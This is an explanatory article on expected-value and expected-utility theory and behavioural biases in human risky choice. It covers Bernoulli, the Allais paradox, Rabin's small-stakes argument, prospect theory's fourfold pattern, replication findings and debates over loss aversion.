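# Expected-value maximisation and behavioural biases as accounts of human risky choice

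## What do expected value, expected utility and bias mean?

Research on risky choice examines how people choose when they know what they might win or lose but not what will happen. Researchers mainly study choices between gambles, which are options with stated payoffs and a probability for each. Many papers call them lotteries or prospects. Expected-value maximisation is the rule of always taking the gamble with the highest average payoff. People break this rule in regular ways, and since the 1970s psychologists and economists have catalogued many of these departures as biases. Other researchers hold that people pursue the average payoff, or the satisfaction it brings, as far as their limited time, attention and precision allow. A third group thinks people follow simple rules that involve no averaging. Much of the vocabulary of this dispute comes from seventeenth- and eighteenth-century mathematicians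 who wrote about dice and coins.

### Expected value

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of $25, with nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 0.10 × $25 = $2.50. A 90% chance of $25 has an expected value of 0.90 × $25 = $22.50. These figures are averages over many plays; a single play pays either $25 or nothing. Someone who played the 10% gamble a thousand times would collect about $2,500, or $2.50 a play.

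In 1657 the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens used this sum to set the fair price of a gamble. In his example, one player hides three shillings in one hand and seven in the other, and a second player picks a hand. Huygens valued the game at ½ × 3 + ½ × 7 = 5 shillings for the second player. Moscati recounts in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* that most scholars in the field accepted the rule between 1660 and 1710.

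### The St Petersburg game

One of those who accepted it, the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, then found a game that made it look absurd. He described a version with a die in 1713, and his colleague Gabriel Cramer simplified it to a coin in 1728. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if heads comes on the first toss, two if it comes on the second, four on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The probability halves with every toss while the prize doubles, so every possible toss adds the same half ducat to the expected value:

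½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

The sum grows without limit. Huygens's rule therefore implies that Paul should pay any price for a single game. But he wins just one ducat half the time, and more than twenty only once in 32 games. Nicolaus remarked that any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell his place for twenty ducats.

Nicolaus suggested that sensible people treat very unlikely events as impossible, and so ignore the game's enormous but improbable prizes. Moscati sees a similarity to probability weighting, now part of prospect theory, which is the idea that people choose as if the probabilities were different from those stated. Cramer instead wrote that people of good sense value money by the use they can make of it. If all sums above about 16.8 million ducats are equally good to Paul, the game is worth around 13 ducats to him. If the value of money to him is proportional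 to the square root of the amount, the game is worth a little under 3 ducats.

Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli reached much the same idea independently. His Latin paper of 1738 is available in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). In it he imagines a very poor man who comes by a lottery ticket that will pay 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. Its expected value is 10,000. Bernoulli thought the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. If both are right, a gamble has no single worth that holds for everyone. He therefore replaced each payoff x by its utility u(x), meaning its worth to the person choosing, and averaged the utilities:

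expected utility = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

where p₁ is the probability of payoff x₁, and so on. To fix the shape of u he assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns. An extra ducat then adds a tenth as much for the owner of 1,000 ducats as for the owner of 100. Adding up such increments gives a logarithm. With logarithmic utility the coin game is worth about three ducats to someone who owns ten, four to someone who owns a hundred and six to someone who owns a thousand.

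This solves only the original game. The mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that the problem returns with larger prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the modern version, in which the prizes double in units of utility, so expected utility is infinite no matter how little an extra ducat is worth. Philosophers still argue about that version, but the idea of utility has lasted in the study of ordinary choices.

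### Risk aversion and the certainty equivalent

Bernoulli's curve is concave, meaning that it keeps rising but ever more slowly, and this shape alone produces risk aversion. In his example, a player who owns 100 ducats stakes 50 of them on a fair coin toss. The player ends with either 50 or 150, so the expected value is still 100. But falling from 100 to 50 lowers logarithmic utility by 0.69, while rising from 100 to 150 raises it by only 0.41, so the player does better not to bet.

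A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount a person judges as good as the gamble. Here it is √(50 × 150), or about 86.6 ducats, which is more than 13 ducats below the expected value. Risk aversion means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value, so a risk-averse person's certainty equivalent is lower than the expected value. If u is a straight line, the two are equal, and expected utility gives the same ranking as expected value. If u bends upwards, the certainty equivalent is higher than the expected value, and the person is risk seeking.

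The gap also depends on the size of the stake relative to the player's fortune. Someone who owns 200 ducats and stakes the same 50 gives up only a little over six. For very small stakes the curve is almost straight, and Bernoulli noted that the old rule then holds approximately. Someone with $1,000 and logarithmic utility should value the 10% chance of $25 at $2.47 and the 90% chance at $22.47, both three cents below expected value. So if a person would swap the 90% chance for a sure $18, something other than the risk aversion Bernoulli described must explain it, unless that person is very poor.

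When stakes are large, Bernoulli's theory explains well some behaviour that looks wasteful under expected-value maximisation. A Petersburg merchant is bringing in goods worth 10,000 rubles by sea. Five ships in a hundred sink on the route, so the expected loss is 500 rubles, but insurance costs 800. A merchant who maximised expected value would never buy it. Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should buy it if his other wealth is less than about 5,043 rubles, and that anyone with more than about 14,243 rubles can sensibly sell him the policy.

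### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Bernoulli assumed that people average their utilities. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern replaced the assumption with a theorem. They started from a person's preferences between gambles and asked what conditions those preferences must meet for expected utility to describe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four such conditions, or axioms. Completeness requires that, given any two gambles, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity requires that someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble that yields either A or C is exactly as good as B. People accept a small risk of death when they cross a street to pick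 up a $10 bill, so continuity can be plausible even when A is death and C is a gain of $10.

The fourth axiom, independence, is the one that matters most for what follows:

if B is at least as good as A, then a gamble that gives B with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as one that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, for every C and every p.

Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok. They are then offered a coin toss that sends them to Amsterdam on tails and to whichever of the two cities they choose on heads. Independence requires them still to choose Cardiff, because Amsterdam is common to both options and should drop out of the comparison. People violate this requirement in some of the best-known experiments on risky choice, although it seems hard to deny in the abstract.

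Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if, and only if, there is a utility function u such that the person ranks gambles by their expected utility. The result also gives a way to measure u. If Amsterdam has utility 0, Cardiff has utility 1, and the person finds Bangkok exactly as good as a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility ¾. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but the preferences determine everything else.

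Experiments must test whether real people satisfy the axioms, because the theorem leaves this open. Its utility function also has a different meaning from Bernoulli's. Bernoulli assumed that people have a feeling for what money is worth to them and choose accordingly. In the later version, preferences come first, and a theorist constructs u to summarise them. Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, points out that one function may even be concave and the other convex for the same person. A concave u inferred from choices therefore does not prove that the chooser gets less satisfaction from each additional unit of money.

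### Three claims in one sentence

"People maximise expected value" can be a claim about what people ought to do, about what they choose, or about what goes on in their heads. The same goes for expected utility.

As a norm, expected-value maximisation means that people should take the option with the highest expected value. No experiment on what people do can refute that by itself. Moscati's history gives the example of a lottery with 10,000 tickets, where winning has a utility of 60,000 and losing a utility of −7. The expected utility of buying a ticket is about −1, against 0 for staying out, so a person ought not to buy one, though he may do so anyway. A norm of this kind also need not be practical advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* illustrates this with arithmetic. Peano's axioms define correct addition, but nobody would teach children to add by reciting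 them. Someone might likewise accept expected utility as the standard of a good choice and still advise against calculating it.

As a prediction, the claim that people maximise expected value means that their choices match those of a maximiser, however they arrive at them. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage took the same view of expected utility in 1948, hypothesising that "individuals behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility". They denied that it mattered whether anyone reports doing so. Such a model is called an as-if model, and records of choices are enough to test it.

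The strongest claim is that people actually carry out the calculation, which makes the theory a process model. In Bernoulli's version, as Moscati describes it, the chooser finds the utility of each outcome, multiplies it by the probability, adds up the products for each gamble, and picks the gamble with the largest total. For two gambles with three outcomes each, that means finding six utilities and doing six multiplications, four additions and a comparison. Moscati thinks it highly doubtful that people do this, because they struggle with much easier sums in studies of mental arithmetic. He also argues that if the calculation were unconscious, the only evidence for it would be the choices themselves, so the theory would really be an as-if model. He seems to dismiss this possibility too quickly, since eye movements, response times and brain activity can all provide evidence about processes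 that people cannot observe in themselves.

Writers often shift from claims about how people should choose to claims about how they do choose, as Bernoulli already did. He wrote that anyone who bets on a mathematically fair game acts irrationally, and a few pages later that his propositions agree perfectly with experience.

### Bias, and four research programmes

"Bias" usually means a systematic departure from a standard. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the term to systematic violations of logic, probability theory and expected utility theory. Errors that fall equally often on either side of the standard are not systematic, so they don't count as bias. Whether a choice departs from the standard also depends on which standard is used. The merchant who pays 800 rubles to avoid an expected loss of 500 departs from expected value, but if he is poor enough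 he conforms to expected utility. The main research programmes disagree about whether a departure is also a mistake.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky founded the programme known as heuristics and biases. In 1974 they argued that people judge by heuristics, mental shortcuts that are fast but fallible, and that these shortcuts cause biases. They largely kept the classical rules as the standard of good judgement and documented how far people fall short of them. In 1979 they published prospect theory, their model of choice between gambles. Lieder and Griffiths object that the programme has proposed so many heuristics that it is often hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation.

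Gerd Gigerenzer, also a psychologist, takes a more favourable view of heuristics. He builds on Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that a sensible strategy has to suit both the environment and the limits of the mind. Simon's best-known example is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. A person who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from might take the second, because all its payoffs lie between $5.50 and $9.75, without looking at the remaining five. In Gigerenzer's programme, ecological rationality, people have a stock of such rules and use them where they work. On this view, a rule that ignores most of the information can be a good one, and failing to compute an expected utility is not in itself a defect.

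John Anderson's rational analysis, from 1990, begins with the problem the mind has to solve and leaves the mental steps for later. The researcher specifies what the mind is trying to achieve, models the environment to which it has adapted, assumes as few limits on computation as possible, and derives the best behaviour. If people behave differently, the researcher revises the assumptions and derives the behaviour again. An apparent bias may therefore be the right answer to a different problem from the one the experimenter had in mind. Researchers have explained the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely, in this way. But because the method assumes so few limits on computation, it cannot account for biases that those limits cause.

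Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths are among the main proponents of resource rationality, which includes those limits in the decision problem. The best way to decide is then the one with the highest expected utility of the result, minus the expected loss of utility from the time and mental effort it takes. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, learning and development have mostly solved this problem already, often with a simple heuristic, so people do not have to solve it each time they choose. *Resource-rational decision making* (Bhui, Lai and Gershman, 2021) distinguishes the approach from older ideas of bounded rationality by the word "optimal", meaning that judgement is the best possible under its constraints rather than merely feasible. A book-length treatment, *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* by Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths, appeared in 2026. In their 2020 article, Lieder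 and Griffiths offered resource rationality as a method for building models rather than a new standard for judging people, and thought it too early to know how resource-rational people are.

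## Which choices do expected value and expected utility fail to explain?

Expected value is easy to refute as a description of behaviour, since people buy insurance that costs more than its expected payout. Expected utility is harder to refute because the utility function can take almost any shape, so a single choice between two gambles rarely contradicts the theory. Experimenters therefore look for sets of choices that no single utility function can produce. The French economist Maurice Allais published the first famous examples in 1953.

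### The common-ratio problem

The simplest example comes from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article on prospect theory. They asked people to choose between

- $3,000 for sure, and
- an 80% chance of $4,000,

and then between

- a 25% chance of $3,000, and
- a 20% chance of $4,000.

Of 95 respondents, 80% took the sure $3,000 in the first question, and 65% took the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second. (The sums were in Israeli pounds, and 3,000 was about a month's income for a typical family.) Someone who maximised expected value would choose the $4,000 gamble both times, because its expected value is $3,200 against $3,000 in the first question and $800 against $750 in the second. Expected utility can explain the first majority choice as ordinary risk aversion, but it rules out the two majority choices together.

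To prove this, set the utility of winning nothing at 0. A person who prefers the sure $3,000 has

u(3,000) > 0.80 × u(4,000).

A person who prefers the 20% chance in the second question has

0.20 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000).

Dividing the second line by 0.25 gives 0.80 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first line. The contradiction holds for any curvature of u and any level of wealth.

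The switch of preference between the two questions violates the independence axiom. Each option in the second question gives a 25% chance of getting the corresponding option from the first and a 75% chance of getting nothing, so an 80% chance of winning becomes a 20% chance. Researchers call the switch the common-ratio effect because dividing both winning probabilities by four leaves their ratio unchanged.

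Kahneman and Tversky also asked people about a two-stage game. Players had a 75% chance of leaving with nothing and a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, where they would receive either $3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of $4,000. They had to choose between these options before the first stage. The overall chances were 25% for the $3,000 and 20% for the $4,000, as in the second question, yet 78% of 141 people chose the $3,000. They seem to have ignored the first stage and treated the $3,000 as certain. Preferences therefore depended on both the probabilities and how the experimenters described them.

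### Allais's original problem

Allais's better-known example, in its usual dollar version, is easiest to follow as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Gamble | 89 tickets | 10 tickets | 1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| 2A | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2B | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose 1A over 1B and 2B over 2A. The two questions differ only in the first column, where both options within each question pay the same. Under expected utility, preferring 1A implies 0.11 × u(1 million) > 0.10 × u(5 million), and preferring 2B implies the reverse. This pattern is the Allais paradox, or common-consequence effect.

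The two problems are closely related. The last 11 tickets offer a choice between $1 million for sure and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. The second question scales the chances of winning in that choice down to 11% of their size, just as the common-ratio problem scales down the chances in the choice between $3,000 and $4,000. In the first question, the other 89 tickets pay $1 million instead of nothing. Allais also gave a common-ratio example in 1953. Its first choice was between 100 million francs for certain and a 98% chance of 500 million, and its second was between a 1% chance of 100 million and a 0.98% chance of 500 million.

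People who manage money professionally show the same pattern. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers a version in which payoffs depended on how far the Dow Jones index moved by the next day. In the first question, 68% preferred a certain $25,000 to a gamble that could pay $25,000, $75,000 or nothing. Both options paid $25,000 if the index fell or rose only a little. When the experimenters removed that shared payment, 77% preferred the gamble. Altogether, 53% of the managers chose the certain $25,000 in the first question and the gamble in the second. This was also the most common pair of choices (46%) among 98 Stanford students who were offered bets on a football game for $10 to $30, with real payment for one student in ten.

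Elif Incekara-Hafalir, Eungsik Kim and Jack Stecher (2020) tested whether people choose 1A in Allais's problem because it is certain, which is the usual explanation, or because it is the only gamble that can never pay nothing. They added a pair in which neither option is certain. Both options pay $8 million on 89 tickets. On the other 11, one pays $1 million, while the other pays $5 million on ten tickets and nothing on the last. Someone who dislikes the prospect of getting nothing has a reason to avoid the second option, but someone who only likes certainty does not. The researchers found support for this "zero effect" and little or none for a certainty effect.

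Neither explanation accounts for every violation of independence. Tversky and Kahneman cite a finding by the economist Drazen Prelec that most people prefer a 2% chance of $20,000 to a 1% chance of $30,000. When a 32% chance of $20,000 is added to both options, most prefer the one with the $30,000 prize. Every option may pay nothing, so none offers a certain prize. People seem to care more about the difference between 1% and 2% than between 33% and 34%.

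### Rabin's argument about small stakes

In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin challenged expected utility's claim that the curvature of u explains why people turn down small bets. Suppose a person refuses an even chance to lose $100 or gain $110, and would refuse it at any level of wealth. Rabin proved that, if u is concave, this person must also refuse an even chance to lose $1,000 or gain any sum, even billions.

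The argument takes two steps. Let r be the utility the person loses when wealth falls by $100 from its present level. Refusing the bet means that gaining $110 adds less than r. Now move the person up by $110. Refusing the bet there means that the next $110 adds less than the most recent $100 did. Those $100 were the top part of the previous $110, and on a concave curve the top part is the least valuable, so they account for at most 100/110 of its utility. Each further $110 thus adds at most 10/11 as much as the one before, and all possible gains together add less than

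r × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11r.

For losses, the second $100 is worth at least as much as the first, again because u is concave. If a person who has lost $200 refuses the bet, losing a third $100 must lower their utility by more than gaining $110 would raise it. That gain would restore all of the second $100, worth at least r, and $10 of the first, worth at least 0.1r. The third $100 is therefore worth at least 1.1r. By the same reasoning, the fourth is worth at least 1.2r and the fifth at least 1.31r, and all ten together are worth more than 14r. The person would therefore refuse an even chance of losing 14r or gaining less than 11r.

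Many people would turn down the small bet, but hardly anyone would turn down the large one if the prize were big enough. Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function avoids the absurdity only by predicting that anyone with more than $1,100 would accept the small bet.

Rabin also worked out versions that restrict the assumption about every level of wealth, which looks like the weak point because nobody has watched the same person refuse the bet while poor and while rich. Even under this weaker assumption, someone who turns down an even chance to lose $100 or gain $105 whenever their total wealth is below $350,000 must, at $340,000, turn down an even chance to lose $4,000 or gain $635,670, a choice few people would defend.

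A second reply concerns what u measures. As Schechter (2006) recounts in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj answered that the problem arises for utility of total wealth but not for utility of income. If u applies to the gain or loss itself, refusing a bet at one level of wealth implies nothing about the curvature of u elsewhere. Critics answer that utility of income treats a person with $10,000 who wins $100 differently from a person who already has $10,100, though both end up equally rich, and that this is prospect theory's reference point under another name. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow outcomes to be either total wealth or changes in wealth, so the dispute is partly about what to call "expected utility". I would put more weight on the substantive point, which both sides accept, that curvature over total wealth cannot explain aversion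 to small bets.

Changing how a theory treats probabilities does not obviously help either. Safra and Segal (2008) showed in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that similar arguments apply to general theories that do not average utilities. Rabin suspected loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Experimenters who later tested the paradox directly found that neither probability weighting nor the curvature of utility explained it, which left reference points as the likely cause.

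### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky built prospect theory to cover all these cases. Most researchers now use cumulative prospect theory, the version from their 1992 article. In it, a person first frames the gamble, which includes settling on a reference point, usually the status quo, and then values the framed gamble. Only the second phase has formulas, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that no formal theory of framing existed.

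The value of a payoff x, measured from the reference point, is

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses.

When α and β are below 1, each additional dollar matters less the further it is from the reference point, so the curve is concave for gains and convex for losses. λ is the coefficient of loss aversion, and when it exceeds 1, losses weigh more than equal gains.

A weighting function turns probabilities into weights:

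w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ) for gains,

and w⁻(p) has the same form for losses, with δ in place of γ. When γ is below 1, the curve is steep near 0 and near 1 and flat in between. At γ = 0.61, a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.055, a 50% chance 0.42 and a 99% chance 0.91. The weight equals the probability at about 34%. A weight is not a belief. Someone who knows perfectly well that the chance is 1% may still choose as if it were larger.

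A gamble with several payoffs needs one more rule. If each probability received its own weight, ten equally likely payoffs between $24.10 and $25 would each have a weight of 0.186, for a total of 1.86. The theory would then value the gamble at well above a sure $25, although it never pays more. To prevent such dominance violations, the 1992 version ranks the payoffs. The weight of a gain is

w⁺(probability of getting at least this much) − w⁺(probability of getting more).

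In a gamble with a 10% chance of $100, a 20% chance of $50, and otherwise nothing, the $100 has a weight of w⁺(0.10) = 0.186 and the $50 has a weight of w⁺(0.30) − w⁺(0.10) = 0.132. The weight is therefore higher than the probability for the best payoff and lower for the middle one. For losses, the ranking starts from the worst outcome. A gamble's value is the sum of each v(x) times its weight, over all gains and losses.

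Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who attended three one-hour sessions for a flat $25. A computer showed each student a gamble and seven sure amounts, asked which they preferred in each case, and then repeated the question with seven more amounts in a narrower range. The median estimates were α = β = 0.88, λ = 2.25, γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69. These figures have become standard despite the small sample, though Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho got a similar γ of 0.56 in a separate analysis of several earlier studies.

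The median parameters reproduce the common-ratio effect. The value of $3,000 is 0.78 times that of $4,000. In the first question, certainty has a weight of 1 and an 80% chance has a weight of only 0.61, so the sure $3,000 is worth clearly more than the gamble on $4,000. In the second question, the weights are 0.29 for $3,000 and 0.26 for $4,000, which are close enough that the option with the larger prize is worth more.

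The parameters estimated from the students do not reproduce the usual answers to Allais's original problem. With α = 0.88, gamble 1B comes out about 1.5 times as good as the sure million, so the model predicts the risky choice in both questions. To get the usual answers with the same weights, α would have to be below about 0.24, so that $5 million felt less than one and a half times as good as $1 million. People may feel that way about millions, since the students were pricing gambles for $400 or less and one exponent may not fit both ranges. But the theory then accounts for the Allais paradox only with parameters chosen to fit it.

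### The fourfold pattern

Logarithmic utility priced the 10% and 90% chances of $25 within a few cents of their expected values. Prospect theory gives quite different prices. A certainty equivalent c must satisfy v(c) = w⁺(p) × v(25), so

c = 25 × w⁺(p)^(1/0.88).

For the 10% chance, the decision weight w⁺ is 0.186 and the price c is about $3.70. For the 90% chance, w⁺ is 0.712 and c is about $17. Replacing w⁺ with w⁻ gives the prices of the corresponding losses. The loss-aversion coefficient λ cancels there because it multiplies both sides of the equation.

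| Gamble | Expected value | Certainty equivalent | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance to win $25 | $2.50 | $3.70 | risk seeking |
| 90% chance to win $25 | $22.50 | $17.00 | risk averse |
| 10% chance to lose $25 | −$2.50 | −$3.34 | risk averse |
| 90% chance to lose $25 | −$22.50 | −$18.71 | risk seeking |

This is the fourfold pattern. The person would pay $3.34 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $25, as when buying insurance, and $3.70 for a 10% chance of winning $25, as when buying a lottery ticket. But when a loss is probable, the person would rather gamble than pay $20 to avoid it.

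Most of the effect comes from the probability weights. If the value function v were a straight line, the two gains would be worth $4.66 and $17.79. Its curvature lowers these values by 96 and 80 cents, so it makes long shots less attractive and increases risk aversion for likely gains.

The students' own prices were similar. Their median price was $9 for a 10% chance of $50 and $37 for a 90% chance. For the same chances of losing $50, it was −$8 and −$39. The median price for a 1% chance of $400, which has an expected value of $4, was $12. At probabilities of 50% and above, all 25 students were mostly risk averse for gains and mostly risk seeking for losses, and 22 showed all four parts of the pattern.

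Individual answers were noisy, however. When students priced the same gamble in different sessions, the two sets of prices correlated at only 0.55 on average. A student's risk aversion for likely gains was also a very weak predictor of the same student's risk aversion for unlikely losses. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that there is no general trait of risk aversion.

### How well the effects replicate

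In 2020 an international team published a replication of 17 of the 20 problems in the 1979 article, with 4,098 participants in 19 countries and 13 languages. The researchers changed only the currencies and amounts. When they pooled the countries, they found a significant preference in the original direction for 15 of the 16 problems that had shown one in 1979. They also tested 13 contrasts between problems, such as the switch in the common-ratio problem, and 12 of them replicated, ten in every country.

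About 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979. In the second common-ratio question, 65% of people had chosen the 20% chance of $4,000 in 1979, but people now split 51% to 49%. The weakest finding was the reflection effect, the reversal of risk attitudes when losses replace gains. It held in 73% of the tests across problems and countries, and one version held in only 16% of countries.

The team also calculated that prospect theory could account for 91% of the pairs of choices, and expected utility for about 44%. This comparison favours prospect theory, which has more free parameters and includes expected utility as a special case, so it could hardly have accounted for fewer pairs. The 47% of pairs that are consistent with prospect theory but not with expected utility are more informative, though even this figure describes groups better than individuals. Philip Millroth and colleagues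 looked for nine such paradoxes within individuals and found nobody who showed them all. The most common number was two.

Successfully repeating the original problems doesn't show whether the effects appear with other numbers. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) collected 143 experimental designs from 39 articles, with 14,909 pairs of choices. The standard effect appeared in 85 designs (59%), was absent in 43 and was reversed in 15. Kahneman and Tversky's own experiment is not included because the raw data are lost. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) counted 81 designs from 29 articles. The paradox appeared in only 38 of them (47%), was absent in 27 and was reversed in 16. They call the paradox "a fragile empirical finding".

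Both effects are more likely when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, when the middle payoff is close to the highest, and when the experimenter states the probabilities directly instead of describing a gamble in stages. The common-ratio effect is also more likely when the experimenter scales the probabilities down by a large factor. Kahneman and Tversky's question has most of these features. A count of designs doesn't measure how people choose in everyday life, because experimenters pick their numbers for a reason, and some were looking for conditions under which the effect breaks down. But no theory in which people always overvalue certainty can explain the reversals.

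Random error can also produce the common-ratio pattern. Scaling down the probabilities shrinks the difference in expected utility between the two options, so a careless or uncertain person will make more mistakes in the second question. Suppose that everyone maximises expected utility and assigns a utility of 0 to $0, 0.85 to $3,000 and 1 to $4,000. The $3,000 option is then better by 0.05 in the first question and by 0.0125 in the second. If random error in each comparison has a standard deviation of 0.05, people choose correctly 84% of the time in the first question and only 60% in the second. About 34% will then show the common-ratio pattern and 10% its reverse, although nobody's preferences violate independence.

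In 2024 McGranaghan, Nielsen, O'Donoghue, Somerville and Sprenger showed that the standard test has this bias built in. They proposed instead asking people what payoff would make the two options equally good, before and after the scaling. Under expected utility, the answer should be the same both times. Using these valuation tests, they found no systematic common-ratio effect. Other theorists have since replied that valuation tests have their own biases under standard assumptions. These theorists devised a stricter test based on pairs of choices and proved it unbiased under the common models of random choice. When they applied it to existing experiments, the effect was still widespread.

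I think noise explains part of the effect. It can make someone who prefers the $3,000 option choose the two options almost equally often in the second question, but it cannot make them choose the other option more often. Noise therefore explains the 51% found in 2020 much better than the 65% found in 1979. Designs in which a clear majority switches remain hard to reconcile with expected utility.

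### How general is loss aversion?

The 1979 problems hardly test loss aversion, so the 2020 replication did not settle anything about it. The 1992 experiment tested it directly by asking students how much they would need to win on one side of a coin to accept a given loss on the other. The median answers were $61 for a loss of $25, $101 for $50, $202 for $100 and $280 for $150, all roughly twice the loss. These students would refuse Rabin's small bet, but if the same ratio held for larger losses, they would still accept an even chance of losing $1,000 for a large enough prize, and so avoid Rabin's absurd conclusion.

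A further comparison suggests that the reference point matters as well as the size of the payoffs. One coin toss offered −$20 or $50. The median student would accept another with a $50 loss only if the prize rose from $50 to $112, which is $62 of additional gain for $30 of additional loss. The experimenters then added $70 to the fixed payoffs, which turned them all into gains. The median student now wanted only $29 more in the higher payoff to make up for a $30 reduction in the lower one.

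Estimates of λ depend on the rest of the model, so researchers can report different degrees of loss aversion from the same choices. If v is a straight line and the two sides of the coin have equal weight, demanding a possible gain of $202 to risk losing $100 implies a λ of 2.02. The full formula with the median parameters, including a λ of 2.25, predicts that people would demand about $274.

Estimates of average loss aversion (λ) differ, which is one reason to treat them with care. In 2024 Alexander Brown, Taisuke Imai, Ferdinand Vieider and Colin Camerer pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.96, with an interval from 1.82 to 2.10. Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart reanalysed raw data from experiments on gambles with both gains and losses and found a λ of only about 1.3. The first figure combines estimates from many models and settings, while the second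 comes from applying one model to a narrower set of experiments. Both are above 1, but a person with a λ of 1.3 would accept many bets that a person with a λ of 2 would refuse.

Some psychologists doubt that there is a stable loss-aversion coefficient λ to estimate. Walasek and Stewart showed in 2015 that the range of payoffs in an experiment can create loss aversion or remove it. When possible gains ran up to $40 and losses only to $20, people looked loss averse. When the ranges were equal they did not, and when losses had the larger range the asymmetry reversed. They argue that people judge an amount by comparing it with others they have recently seen. In the first case, a $20 loss is the largest loss on offer, whereas a $20 gain is near the middle of the range of gains.

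David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that the evidence does not support loss aversion as a general principle. In their view, losses sometimes outweigh gains, but not always, and much of the supposed evidence shows only that people tend to leave things as they are. Kellen Mrkva and colleagues replied in 2020 with five samples totalling 17,720 people. They found loss aversion in every sample, though it was weaker among people who knew more about what they were choosing.

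## How closely do people's choices follow expected value?

Allais and his successors chose their numbers to produce violations, so their problems give little idea of how far people's choices stray from expected value in general. Researchers can estimate this by giving people many pairs of options and counting how often they choose the one with the higher expected value, but the count depends heavily on which pairs they use.

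The table below shows what three accounts predict for five choices. The accounts are expected value, prospect theory with the median parameters from 1992, and a simple rule, with no averaging, of taking whichever option has the higher chance of winning something.

| Option A | Option B | Expected value | Prospect theory | Higher chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of $25 | 10% chance of $25 | A | A | A |
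| $20 for sure | 50% chance of $25 | A | A | A |
| $10 for sure | 80% chance of $40 | B | B | A |
| $20 for sure | 90% chance of $25 | B | A | A |
| $3 for sure | 10% chance of $25 | A | B | A |

Someone who followed prospect theory exactly and someone who followed the simple rule would each match expected value in three of the five choices. With 95 more questions like the first, each would match it in 98 of 100. A high match rate is therefore weak evidence that someone follows expected value. Only the fourth and fifth questions can distinguish expected value from prospect theory, and only the third and fourth can distinguish it from the simple rule.

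Counting matches also treats a choice that gives up a little money the same as one that gives up a lot. Taking the sure $20 in the fourth question gives up $2.50 on average, while taking the 10% chance in the first gives up $20. Some researchers therefore measure efficiency, which is a person's expected earnings as a share of the highest expected earnings available. People who give the usual pair of answers to the common-ratio problem choose options with expected values of $3,000 and $800, when the best available were $3,200 and $800. Their efficiency is 95%, although no utility function can produce both answers.

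People respond to the size of payoffs. In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered the same people the same bets with different prizes, and found that each person accepted more often as the prize rose. Every serious theory of risky choice predicts this, so to show that people follow expected value in particular, researchers need to test choices for which the theories make different predictions.

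### Sorting people into types

Asking people for certainty equivalents is one way to distinguish expected value from prospect theory, because the two imply different prices for the same gamble. Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010), in *Risk and Rationality*, used certainty equivalents from two Swiss experiments and one Chinese one, all with real gains and losses, to find out whether everyone distorts probabilities a little or only some people do.

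They used a finite mixture model, which treats the sample as a blend of a few types. Each type has its own value function and weighting function. For two types, the probability of observing one person's answers is

π₁ × f₁ + π₂ × f₂,

where π₁ and π₂ are the shares of the two types in the population, and f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities that a person of each type would give those answers. A computer searches for the shares and parameters that make everybody's answers, taken together, as probable as possible. The researchers do not decide in advance who belongs to which type, or that one type must maximise expected value. Once they have the estimates, the probability that a particular person belongs to type 1 is

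π₁f₁ / (π₁f₁ + π₂f₂).

Suppose that type 1 makes up 20% of the population, and that each of a person's answers is 1.5 times as probable under type 1 as under type 2. One such answer raises the probability that the person is type 1 from 20% to 27%, and twenty raise it to 99.9%. A long series of prices can therefore classify people sharply even when each price is noisy.

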